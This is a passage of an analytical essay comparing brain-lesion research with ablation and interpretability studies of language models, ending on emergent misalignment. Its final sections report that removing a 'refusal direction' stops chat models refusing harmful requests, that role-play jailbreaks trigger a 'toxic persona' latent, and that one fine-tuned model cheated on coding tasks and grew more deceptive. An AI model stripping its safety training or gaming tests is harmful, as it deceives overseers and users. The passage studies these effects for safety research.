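A small example shows why this can be more precise than removing a neuron. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The model represents a harmful request by the direction (0.8, 0.6) and French text by the direction (0.6, −0.8), so each neuron carries both features. A harmful request in French, with a strength of 2 for harm and 1 for French, produces these activations:

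2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (2.2, 0.4)

Later layers can recover both strengths by projecting the activations onto each direction, which gives 2 for harm and 1 for French. If a researcher sets the first neuron to zero, the activations become (0, 0.4), and the strengths fall to 0.24 for harm and −0.32 for French. The model has lost most of its information about harm, and it no longer represents the language correctly. A researcher who tested only harmful requests might miss the effect on language and call the first neuron a "harm neuron".

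Subtracting the harm direction works better. It leaves (0.6, −0.8), which has a strength of 0 for harm and still 1 for French. French keeps its full strength only because the two directions are perpendicular. Real models represent more features than they have neurons, so many directions overlap, and removing one weakens others.

Removing the shared neuron creates a problem like the one that misled researchers who removed monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex by suction, which also cut fibers from other regions. But the neuron takes part in both features, while those fibers were only passing through. A closer counterpart to the fibers is the token's vector, which carries the contributions of all earlier layers toward the output. Zeroing only what one layer adds leaves the earlier contributions intact, just as a toxin that kills only cell bodies spares the fibers. Zeroing the whole vector at that layer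 destroys those contributions too, as suction destroys the fibers.

### Donkey Kong transistors

Even a lesion that removes only the intended part can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. The "behaviors" they studied were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

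"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing a simulated processor's transistors one at a time and checking whether it could still start each of three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher following the usual logic of lesion studies would call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

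The transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and a game fails if it happens to need the broken circuit when it starts. Labeling a transistor by the game that fails without it therefore misdescribes what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and expect the labels would not hold for other games.

The paper's other methods did little better. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of them was directly responsible for it. Activity averaged over parts of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products. A statistical method for tracing influence between parts found some real connections and missed others. A technique for summarizing the activity of all the transistors picked out the processor's clock signal but didn't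 explain how the processor computes.

One objection is that brains have far more redundancy than processors, and healthy tissue can take over from damaged tissue, so fewer individual parts should be indispensable. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but see no reason why the methods should work better on a more complicated system. A video game is also arguably a poor test, because it uses nearly every part of the processor at once. They agree that the lesions might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. Neuropsychologists try to design tasks that isolate one operation, but few tasks for people or language models do.

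The removals showed that the transistors were necessary for starting Donkey Kong, but it was a mistake to name them after the game. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake with a component that a model needs in order to lie on a certain set of prompts. The component might do something more general, such as tracking which character in a story knows what, and the only way to find out is to test it on tasks that involve no lying.

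### Language models with artificial aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, usually from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Several teams have recently damaged language models on purpose and scored the results with clinical tests of aphasia. This is the most developed direct transfer of neuropsychology to AI models. It has an advantage over the study of antisocial behavior because clinicians have detailed categories of language errors that apply to text from both people and models. The teams disagree about whether damaged models make the same kinds of errors as people with aphasia.

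The case for similarity comes mainly from *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of South Carolina. The researchers added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images, one layer at a time. They then had the damaged model name pictures and complete sentences from tests that stroke patients had taken. They used patients' results (214 for naming and 184 for sentences) to build statistical models that predict where the brain damage is from the kinds of errors a person makes. They fed the language model's errors into these statistical models to get a hypothetical brain lesion, then compared it with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar.

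The imaginary lesion resembled those patients' lesions more than it resembled the lesions of randomly chosen patients in 67.1 percent of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3 percent of 2,228 sentence conditions. By chance, this would happen in about half. The median correlation rose by only 0.07 for naming and 0.08 for sentences.

The statistical models predict similar lesions from similar errors, no matter what produced the errors. A program that picked wrong words at random, in the same proportions as a given patient, would therefore pass the test too. The result shows that the damaged model's errors often fall within the human range, but it does not show that the model is organized like a brain. Fridriksson and colleagues themselves caution that the match does not imply a shared mechanism.

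In a related study, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged the same model in 4,000 ways, varying the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise. They ran each setting 50 times with different random numbers and sorted the answers into seven categories, including correct answers, related words, invented words and no answer. For 97.8 percent of 278 patients, they found a run that matched the patient in at least six of the seven categories.

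Much of that success comes from having 200,000 runs to choose from. When the researchers drew only five settings at random for each patient, they found a match for 34.9 percent of patients. They also generated artificial results in which each category was as common as in the damaged model but the categories no longer varied together. Five draws from these matched 25.8 percent. Damaging the model therefore captures something about how human errors vary together, but much less than one might infer from the 97.8 percent match rate. Restricting the noise to the units most involved in naming did not improve the match.

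The model also rarely made the common human error of replacing a word with a real word that sounds like it, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". These errors made up at most 8.4 percent of answers at the most susceptible layer, compared with an average of about 38 percent among patients for whom they were the dominant error. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's vocabulary, which is not organized by sound.

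Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They studied five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion parameters. For each lesion, they set between a quarter and all of the weights in one part of one layer to zero. They made 2,528 lesions and collected 112,426 outputs. They then used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check each output for 21 symptoms from a clinical test, along with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from people with aphasia and healthy controls.

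Every symptom tested for appeared in the damaged models, but in very different proportions than in the human texts. The meaning was unclear in 45.2 percent of the human texts and 14.4 percent of the models' outputs. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2 percent of human texts and 0.3 percent of outputs. Repetitive loops were more common in the models, appearing in 43.4 percent of outputs and 10.9 percent of human texts. Among the texts that speech-language experts had labeled, 50 of the 306 from people fit a classic aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 from models did.

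Some of this difference may come from the procedure. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops, and Gemini's judgments of individual symptoms sometimes differed from another scorer's. But replacing weights with their mean instead of zero gave very similar results. Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasia reflects how the brain happens to be organized, rather than what must go wrong in any damaged system that uses language.

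The two sides are partly answering different questions. Yang and colleagues ask whether some form of damage can reproduce a patient's picture-naming errors, and with enough attempts it nearly always can. Roll and colleagues ask what damage usually does to longer text. The second question matters more for using neuropsychology to understand models, and the evidence on it favors the skeptics.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a problem directly relevant to the search for dispositions. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier to distinguish types of aphasia from healthy speech and from machine gibberish, then searched for sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's answer look aphasic. They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts.

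The damage carried over to new prompts, but models with a "Broca" or "Wernicke" lesion showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The two kinds of lesion also shared about half their heads, three times as many as expected by chance. The search had found heads that were important for language in general and a combination that happened to produce the right label for one story. A lesion that makes a model deceptive in one scenario would need to make it deceptive in others too before anyone could say that it had changed a disposition.

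### When other components compensate

The opposite error is to conclude that a component doesn't matter because removing it changes little. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name.

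McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a much larger Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They removed one layer's contribution at a time while the model processed 1,209 prompts that each required it to recall a fact. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late feed-forward layers that normally reduce the score of the most likely next token reduced it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

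Researchers call this self-repair. They measure it by comparing how much a component directly adds to the correct token's score with how much the score falls when that component is removed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head that adds 0.5. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

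Self-repair is less purposeful than its name suggests. Before a model computes its output, it rescales each vector to a standard size. Removing one component often makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. They also found that the compensation varies greatly from one token to the next and sometimes more than makes up for what was removed. Unlike recovery after a stroke, self-repair requires no learning or time, because the weights stay the same and the other components are only responding to a different input.

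An early explanation was that models learn self-repair because some developers randomly switch off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a model trained without this technique. Why self-repair occurs is still unclear, but researchers have become better at finding the components responsible. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding components that matter more once others are removed. In GPT-2 small, adding eight of these components to the known circuit for the "Mary" task roughly halved the gap between how the circuit and the full model responded to ablation, from 0.47 to 0.24.

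Because of self-repair, finding no effect from a single ablation is only weak evidence that the removed part was unimportant. Similarly, a patient's normal behavior after a slowly growing lesion does not show that the lost tissue never mattered. In a model, unlike in a patient, researchers can also remove the suspected backups and see whether the behavior then disappears.

### Locating a fact and editing it

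Another assumption is that the place where a model handles something is also the best place to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where models store facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. In their method, causal tracing, a researcher corrupts the name of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations in one place at a time. The places where this brings the answer back seem to carry the fact. They then edited weights in the layers they had identified with tracing, and the models gave the new answers.

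*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing had not helped researchers choose which layer to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. If you already knew which layer had been edited, the tracing result added almost nothing to a prediction of whether the edit would succeed. This is probably because tracing shows where information passes on its way to the output, while an edit can succeed anywhere it can override that information.

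Later work was less discouraging. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues edited the components that look up a fact, rather than those with the largest effect on the output. These edits held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. Location can therefore guide an intervention, but only if researchers know what the component at that location does. Even if a probe detects deception well in layer 20, that layer may not be the right place to correct it.

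### What a sound ablation needs

To show that a component matters for a particular behavior, researchers first need to compare removing it with removing similar components chosen at random. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for the components most involved when a model learns from the speech of people with aphasia. Destroying the top 2 percent lowered scores on a language test more than destroying a random 2 percent.

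However, a targeted lesion can do more damage than a random removal of the same size because it hits components that matter for everything. In one of the two models in that study, lesions meant to produce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia led to similarly low scores, which suggests that they damaged much of the same machinery. The two lesions had more distinct effects in the other model, which divides its work among separate "experts" and uses only a few for each token. A stricter comparison would be with random removals that harm the model's general performance as much as the targeted lesions do.

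Researchers need to check unrelated abilities for the same reason. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used language models to predict brain activity in people listening to *The Little Prince*. Removing 1 percent of the weights that mattered across English, Chinese and French made the predictions 60 percent less accurate. But in one model the same removal raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million, which means the model could hardly process language. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this general collapse could explain part of their result, even though they included random removals, and they recommend comparisons that hold overall performance constant. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that one of the 1,560 microprocessor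 transistors whose removal stopped every game was specifically responsible for Pitfall.

Finally, researchers can restore the missing activity and see whether normal behavior returns. They need to check for normal behavior because the symptom can disappear without it. In the aphasia experiments with Cinderella, for most of the heads in a typical lesion, restoring that head alone stopped the aphasic speech, but 80 percent of the resulting answers were gibberish and only 13 percent resembled healthy speech.

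The researchers also tried to reverse the lesions by subtracting a direction for the relevant type of aphasia. This removed the symptom in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of those answers were gibberish. Subtracting a random direction removed the symptom in 50 or 51 cases. If the researchers had neither tested random directions nor counted gibberish separately, the subtraction would have looked like a nearly perfect cure.

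### The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and losing this behavior is the closest parallel in a language model to a patient's loss of restraint. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models. In each one, they found a direction from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when they removed this direction throughout it, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

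This evidence meets several of the standards above. The effect works in both directions, which general damage could not easily explain. The models also kept nearly all of their performance on most standard tests, although they did worse on one that measures truthfulness. This resembles the case of EVR, who lost his social judgment but still did well on cognitive tests. The evidence is also far more precise than anything known about the vmPFC, given the fiber problem.

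In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues later found several directions, rather than a single one, that can each control refusal. Some of these directions are largely independent of one another. Removing one direction can therefore be enough to disable refusal even if the model also represents refusal elsewhere. Similarly, damage to the vmPFC can remove a patient's restraint even if restraint depends on a wider network.

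*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that models use one direction to represent whether a request is harmful and another to represent whether to refuse it. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may therefore still represent them as harmful. Such a model is reminiscent of the vmPFC patients in the moral dilemma experiments, who seemed to know the rules against harming people but lacked the aversion that usually goes with them.

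The parallel does not extend to motive. A model without its refusal direction complies with more requests, including harmful ones, but these experiments do not show it deceiving users or pursuing harm on its own. Patients with vmPFC damage act badly without being asked. Loss of refusal is closer to extreme obedience than to psychopathy, and a model could also be deceptive while still refusing every request it should.

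## Looking for one brain network behind scattered lesions

Most of the patients discussed so far had damage to the vmPFC, but some people have begun to commit crimes after damage elsewhere, including in the temporal lobes. This is hard to explain if restraint depends on a single region. The damaged regions may belong to a network in which damage to any part has the same effect, or the cases may have nothing in common except the crimes. To find out, researchers need a method that detects a shared network when there is one and not otherwise. Since January 2026, neuroscientists have been arguing about whether the most popular method would find one in any set of lesions.

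### Seventeen lesions followed by crime

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, collected 17 cases in which a previously normal person began to behave criminally after a brain lesion. They included only cases where the lesion was known to have come first, because a lesion discovered after a crime may be unrelated to it. Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in Texas in 1966, had a small tumor pressing on his amygdala. According to the review *Forensic neuropathology* (2026), most of the experts involved stressed that nobody could establish a link between the tumor and the killings.

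The 17 lesions were in the medial prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex and various parts of both temporal lobes. No single region was damaged in all 17 cases. Darby and colleagues therefore used lesion network mapping, a method dating from 2015. It relies on functional connectivity, which measures how closely the activity of two places in the brain rises and falls together. Patients rarely have a scan from before their injury, so researchers use scans of healthy people, often 1,000 of them, taken while they were not doing a task.

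The researchers outline each patient's lesion on a standard brain template. They then use the healthy scans to calculate how strongly activity at that location correlates with activity everywhere else, which gives a map of the regions normally connected to the damaged tissue. They overlay the patients' maps and look for regions that appear in all or nearly all of them, since even lesions far apart in the brain may be connected to the same regions.

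All 17 lesions had functional connections to the same set of regions. Other studies had linked these regions to moral judgment, value-based decisions and theory of mind (working out what other people think), but not to cognitive control or empathy. If that is right, acquired criminality is not mainly a failure of self-control. But those studies labeled each region by the tasks that activated it, and a region that is active during moral judgment may do something more general. The same objection applies to the "Donkey Kong transistors".

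Darby and colleagues also compared the 17 lesions with lesions that had caused four other neuropsychiatric syndromes, and found that the pattern of connections was unique to the criminal cases. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Brain lesions and criminal behavior linked to moral decision-making network* (2017), the lesions behind criminal behavior were more strongly connected to this network than the other lesions were, which suggests that the connection is specific to criminal behavior. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the mapping in 23 more cases, in which the records implied but did not prove that the lesion came before the crimes.

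One expert told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, at the time that the study has the usual bias of case reports toward positive findings. Michael Fox, the study's senior author, acknowledged in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) that his team did not yet know the approach's predictive value.

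### The right uncinate fasciculus

In a second study, *White matter disconnection in acquired criminality*, Kletenik, Filley and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at the brain's wiring. They examined white matter, the bundles of fibers that carry signals between regions, and especially the right uncinate fasciculus, which links the amygdala and the front of the temporal lobe to the orbitofrontal cortex. Earlier scans of offenders had shown abnormalities in this bundle, but couldn't establish whether these had contributed to the crimes.

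The researchers compared 17 people whose criminal behavior began after a lesion with 706 people whose lesions had caused other symptoms, such as memory loss or depression. Dolan (2025), in *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract damage*, reports that 71 percent of the lesions in the criminal group crossed the right uncinate fasciculus, compared with 14 percent in the other group. Based on the p-value in the abstract, which Neuroscience News reproduces in *Brain Injury Could Explain Sudden Criminal Behavior*, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 20 million attempts if the groups did not really differ.

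Kletenik and colleagues then tested all 68 tracts in an atlas of white matter. The right uncinate had the strongest association with criminal behavior, followed by the forceps minor, which joins the two frontal lobes. The researchers found the same result when they analyzed every possible white matter connection, without assuming in advance which tracts mattered, and when they looked only at violent crimes.

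This finding is relevant to the fiber problem in the monkey experiments. The right uncinate ends in the orbitofrontal cortex, so a tumor or hemorrhage there can easily damage it. Some effects that neurologists have attributed to lost frontal cortex could therefore come from a severed connection with the temporal lobe.

Damage to the tract is not nearly enough to explain a crime. In this collection, 71 percent of the criminal group is only 12 people, and 14 percent of the comparison group is about 99. Dolan notes that lesions causing mania, confabulation (sincerely reporting false memories) and Capgras delusion (the belief that an impostor has replaced a familiar person) also tend to involve the tract, though less strongly. Christopher Filley, one of the researchers, writes in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* (2026) that many people with damage to the right uncinate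 commit no violent crimes, and that most people who commit crimes have no such damage.

Darby and Fox worked on both this study and the earlier one, and the two have the same number of cases, so the patients are very probably the same people. If so, the uncinate result is a new analysis of the same cases, and the bias in which cases get published affects both studies equally.

### A proposed network for psychopathy

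A 2024 preprint applied similar reasoning to people whose psychopathy did not begin with a brain injury. It pooled 23 functional MRI studies that compared 534 people with psychopathy to 594 controls. Each study had reported the coordinates where the groups' brain activity differed most. A standard meta-analysis found no region where these coordinates clustered more than chance would predict, and no more than two of the 23 studies found a difference in the same place.

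The researchers then drew a sphere with a radius of 4 millimeters around each coordinate and treated each study's spheres as one lesion. They used scans of 1,000 healthy people to map the regions functionally connected to each study's spheres. Agreement rose from two studies to 20. They called the result the Psychopathy Network and reported that it correlated at 0.50 with Darby and colleagues' lesion network. The correlation rose to 0.61 when they included only studies of people from prisons, probation and forensic hospitals. The vmPFC and the amygdala, the regions most often named in theories of psychopathy, were not among the network's central hubs.

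We would expect the increase from two studies to 20 if psychopathy disturbed a network at different points in different experiments, but also if the method produced agreement wherever researchers placed the spheres.

### Why random lesions can give the same map

According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* (2026), Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, became suspicious in December 2024 when he was applying the method to schizophrenia and noticed that a published network for psychosis looked like the ones for addiction and depression. He then found much the same map in papers on migraine, insomnia and vertigo. Some overlap would make sense, since people with schizophrenia smoke more than average, but he could think of no link between psychosis and migraine.

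van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, traced the similarity to the arithmetic. Suppose researchers divide the brain into regions and record the average connectivity between every pair in a table, C. Each row of C is one region's map of connections. To map a patient's lesion, they look up the row for the damaged region. To map a group of patients, they add or average the rows. If m₁ is a list with a 1 for the region damaged in the first patient and 0 for every other region, and the other patients have similar lists, then

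network map = (m₁ × C) + (m₂ × C) + … = (m₁ + m₂ + …) × C

The patients contribute only the number of lesions in each region. Everything else comes from C, which is the same in a study of crime as in a study of migraine.

An invented brain with four regions shows the consequence. Region W is a hub, strongly connected to the other three regions, which are only weakly connected to each other. For simplicity, a region's connection to itself counts as zero.

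| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **X** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Y** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Z** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Three people commit crimes after lesions in X, Y and Z. The rows for X, Y and Z average 0.60 for W, 0.10 for X, 0.10 for Y and 0.07 for Z. All three lesion sites connect strongly to W, so a researcher might call W the center of a crime network, although none of the patients had damage there.

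If two people with amnesia have lesions in X and a third has a lesion in Z, their average is 0.63 for W, 0.03 for X, 0.17 for Y and 0.07 for Z, so W again has the highest score. If there is one lesion in every region, the average is the bottom row of the table, which shows each region's total, divided by four. W still scores about twice as high as any other region. Network scientists call a region's total its degree. The more evenly the lesions are spread over the brain, the closer the map comes to showing each region's degree.

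Real brains have many more regions, but van den Heuvel and colleagues found that the map still converges quickly. Its correlation with degree was already above 0.44 with ten scattered lesions, and above 0.62 with 20 to 25, a typical number for these studies. Darby and colleagues had 17 lesions. When lesions cluster in one part of the brain, the map instead mostly shows which regions normally work with that part.

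The researchers also reanalyzed 102 published maps. The average correlation between them, ignoring sign, was 0.40, and the same few regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, appeared in up to 74 percent of the maps. By that standard, the correlation of 0.50 between the psychopathy and crime networks is unremarkable. The maps for post-traumatic stress disorder and for cognitive decline after brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease correlated at 0.73.

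In another test, van den Heuvel and colleagues replaced lesions that disrupt people's sense of controlling their own actions with lesions in random places. They did this 1,000 times. The maps from the random lesions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original map.

Hubs may be vulnerable points that many disorders share. Van den Heuvel and colleagues accept this possibility but deny that the maps are evidence for it. When they scrambled the connections in C while preserving each region's number of connections, the maps for several conditions still came out much the same, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.94. The scrambled table no longer described a brain, so the similarity could not have come from the biology of the disorders.

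### The replies

Shan Siddiqi, a Harvard psychiatrist who has co-authored more than 30 papers using the method, once had the same worry. Askham (2026), in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Siddiqi was skeptical because every map came from the same healthy brains, but changed his mind after repeatedly failing to break the method. In February 2026, working with neuroimaging statisticians, he and Fox posted a reanalysis of their own data. They concluded that the maps contain information about particular conditions and that the critique rests on a misunderstanding of how researchers use the method.

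Their main argument is that overlap is only the first step. Careful studies also test for specificity by checking whether the lesions behind one symptom are more strongly connected to a region than lesions behind other symptoms. The hub pattern appears in both groups, so it should largely cancel out. Siddiqi says that van den Heuvel's team did not run this test. Fox concedes that he and his colleagues never published a clear guide to the procedure, and that readers could easily have missed how much depends on it.

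Van den Heuvel and colleagues discussed the specificity test and simulated it. They generated about 500,000 artificial lesions in sets of 50 and measured the overlap within each set on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). At an average overlap of 0.08, 10 percent of the sets passed both the overlap test and the specificity test. At 0.16, 64 percent passed both, and above 0.25 nearly all did. These lesions were not linked to any symptom, so passing could not have revealed the network behind one. The specificity test does still detect that lesions are placed differently from those in the comparison group. This is information about the patients, though less than the name "network" suggests.

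Another remedy is a null model, a large set of artificial results that show what chance alone would produce. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each lesion to random places 10,000 times, keeping its size and shape and the overlap between lesions. They counted a region only if the real lesions were connected to it more consistently than the moved ones were. Hubs therefore needed more consistent connections to count than other regions did.

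The networks for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering passed. Nothing passed for migraine, for 100 synthetic lesions, or for 100 lesions mixed from ten conditions, so this version of the method doesn't find a network in every set of lesions. The amnesia result is the most persuasive success. About half of the lesions in that dataset are in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, yet the map highlighted the hippocampus, which decades of independent research had already tied to memory. The vision result is less impressive because lesions that impair sight tend to be in the visual system.

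Van den Heuvel and colleagues had also used null models, and 70 of the 78 maps for which they had lesion data did not differ significantly from maps of random lesions. They also object to the method itself, because random lesions mostly reproduce the hub pattern and so the artificial maps do not cover a meaningful range of alternatives. The two teams built their null models differently and tested different sets of conditions. Their results are compatible if most published networks are nonspecific and a minority are real.

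Several other groups posted replies, most of them arguing that the critique overstated the similarity. Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash, who also proposed null models, consider it biologically meaningful that the maps reproduce the brain's general organization. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal that published it, thinks the original criticism stands but that the shared pattern may be interesting in itself. She and her colleagues reported in a preprint that maps built from patients' symptoms also converge on a similar pattern across unrelated conditions. But a pattern common to unrelated conditions cannot explain why some patients commit crimes while others get migraines.

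Researchers can also judge a map by whether it predicts anything about new patients. Askham describes a 2020 study in which lesion network mapping failed to predict people's deficits after a stroke. But Aaron Boes, one of the method's developers, told The Transmitter his lab often finds that the maps improve predictions. Stroke researchers can settle this by testing hundreds of patients, but lesions followed by crime are so rare that nobody has a comparable sample.

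Researchers are already changing how they test for such networks. A July 2026 study, *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application*, compared 21 cases with 97 lesions that had caused other symptoms and, separately, with randomly placed points the same size as the lesions, which together make a stricter test than either comparison alone.

### How far comparison lesions protect the criminality findings

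Darby and colleagues' best-known result, that all 17 lesions connect to one network, does not depend on comparison lesions. The critique therefore applies to it fully, because hubs would produce much of this overlap even if the lesions were unrelated. The 23 additional cases do not help much by themselves, since a method that gives similar maps for unrelated lesions will also appear to replicate.

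The claim that the pattern is unique to criminal behavior is better protected because it rests on the comparison with four other syndromes. In *The origins of evil*, Dugré and Potvin (2022) studied lesions from 17 people who had become antisocial, using a different kind of map that shows which regions are active together across 143 imaging studies of antisocial behavior. They used 655 control lesions to determine what results to expect by chance.

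The four-region brain shows what such comparisons can achieve. Subtracting the amnesia map from the crime map leaves −0.03 for W, +0.07 for X, −0.07 for Y and 0 for Z. The hub has almost disappeared, as Siddiqi and Fox would expect. But the two groups differ by only one patient, who had a lesion in Y in the crime group and in X in the amnesia group, and the whole remaining pattern comes from that difference. In general, if p and q are the shares of lesions in each region for the two groups, the difference between the maps is

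(p − q) × C

The comparison shows that lesions followed by crime are in different places from lesions that cause other symptoms, because the difference would be zero if the two groups' lesions were in the same places. It cannot show by itself that a distant region in the map, damaged in few or none of the patients, helps produce crime. That requires independent evidence, like the evidence that links the hippocampus to amnesia.

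Most of this doesn't apply to Kletenik and colleagues' main result. Researchers can tell whether a lesion crosses the right uncinate fasciculus from the lesion's location, without averaging rows of a connection table. The 706 comparison lesions also show how often brain damage crosses the tract in patients with other symptoms. It is still unclear whether the tract itself matters or merely runs through the part of the brain where these 17 people happened to have damage. The tract stood out among 68, which makes the first explanation more likely, but lesions often damage neighboring tracts together.

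The psychopathy network is the most vulnerable to the critique. The psychopathy study tested whether connectivity differed from zero, and according to the critique, almost any set of coordinates would pass that test. The closest parallel in Cui and colleagues' study is migraine, where the "lesions" were also coordinates from pooled imaging studies, and where no region remained significant when tested against the null model. The migraine data had only 11 points, so this result doesn't prove that the psychopathy network would fail too. When Cui and colleagues used coordinates from hundreds of experiments on language and movement, they recovered the expected networks. But language and movement activate well-established regions, whereas the psychopathy studies had no region in common.

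The choice of comparison patients matters as much as the statistics. Cui and colleagues point out that lesions pooled from many unrelated conditions are close to a random scatter over the brain, so differing from them is a fairly easy test to pass. They recommend comparing related symptoms, as they did with people unaware of being blind and people unaware of being paralyzed. Boes likewise recommends comparison groups that closely match the patients of interest. For crime, the most informative comparison would be with people who have damage in the same frontal or temporal areas but have remained law-abiding. Case reports will hardly ever include such people, but a study like the one of Vietnam veterans could.

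## Looking for one direction behind many misaligned models

Models can become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, wrong medical advice or risky financial tips. These different datasets lead to similar behavior, which resembles the puzzle of why lesions in different parts of the brain can be followed by crime. The most popular explanation for the models is that fine-tuning shifts each one's activations in the same direction.

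### Subtracting one average from another

Researchers usually find a misalignment direction by taking a difference of means, the method already described for a deception direction. They ask a fine-tuned model many questions, use another AI model to sort its answers into misaligned and aligned ones, and record the activations at one layer for each answer. They average the activations over the tokens in each answer, so that long answers don't count more than short ones, and then over all the answers of each kind. The direction is the average for misaligned answers minus the average for aligned ones.

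Researchers then test the direction by steering and ablation. They use a random direction of the same length as a control, because a strong enough push in any direction changes what a model writes.

To compare the directions from two models, researchers calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. Comparing directions is meaningful only for models fine-tuned from the same original, since the activations of unrelated models have no common coordinates. Two random directions in a model with 5,120 activations per token typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

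### The case for a shared direction

In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted directions from models that had become misaligned after training on different datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8, though they dispute how general the result is. Haseeb and Tahir recount in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) that Soligo and colleagues could also use a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

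Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched for a direction without deciding in advance what it should represent. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents, which are the entries in their sparse autoencoder's dictionary, by how much more active each had become. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. This left ten latents that made the original model misaligned when added and made misaligned models behave better when subtracted.

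The "toxic persona" latent was the most powerful. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a role. Adding it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters from the text they are first trained on, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other behavior.

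The change in this latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents. Their experiments with mixtures of good and bad data are more persuasive. The latent became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only at higher proportions; 25 percent was enough for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

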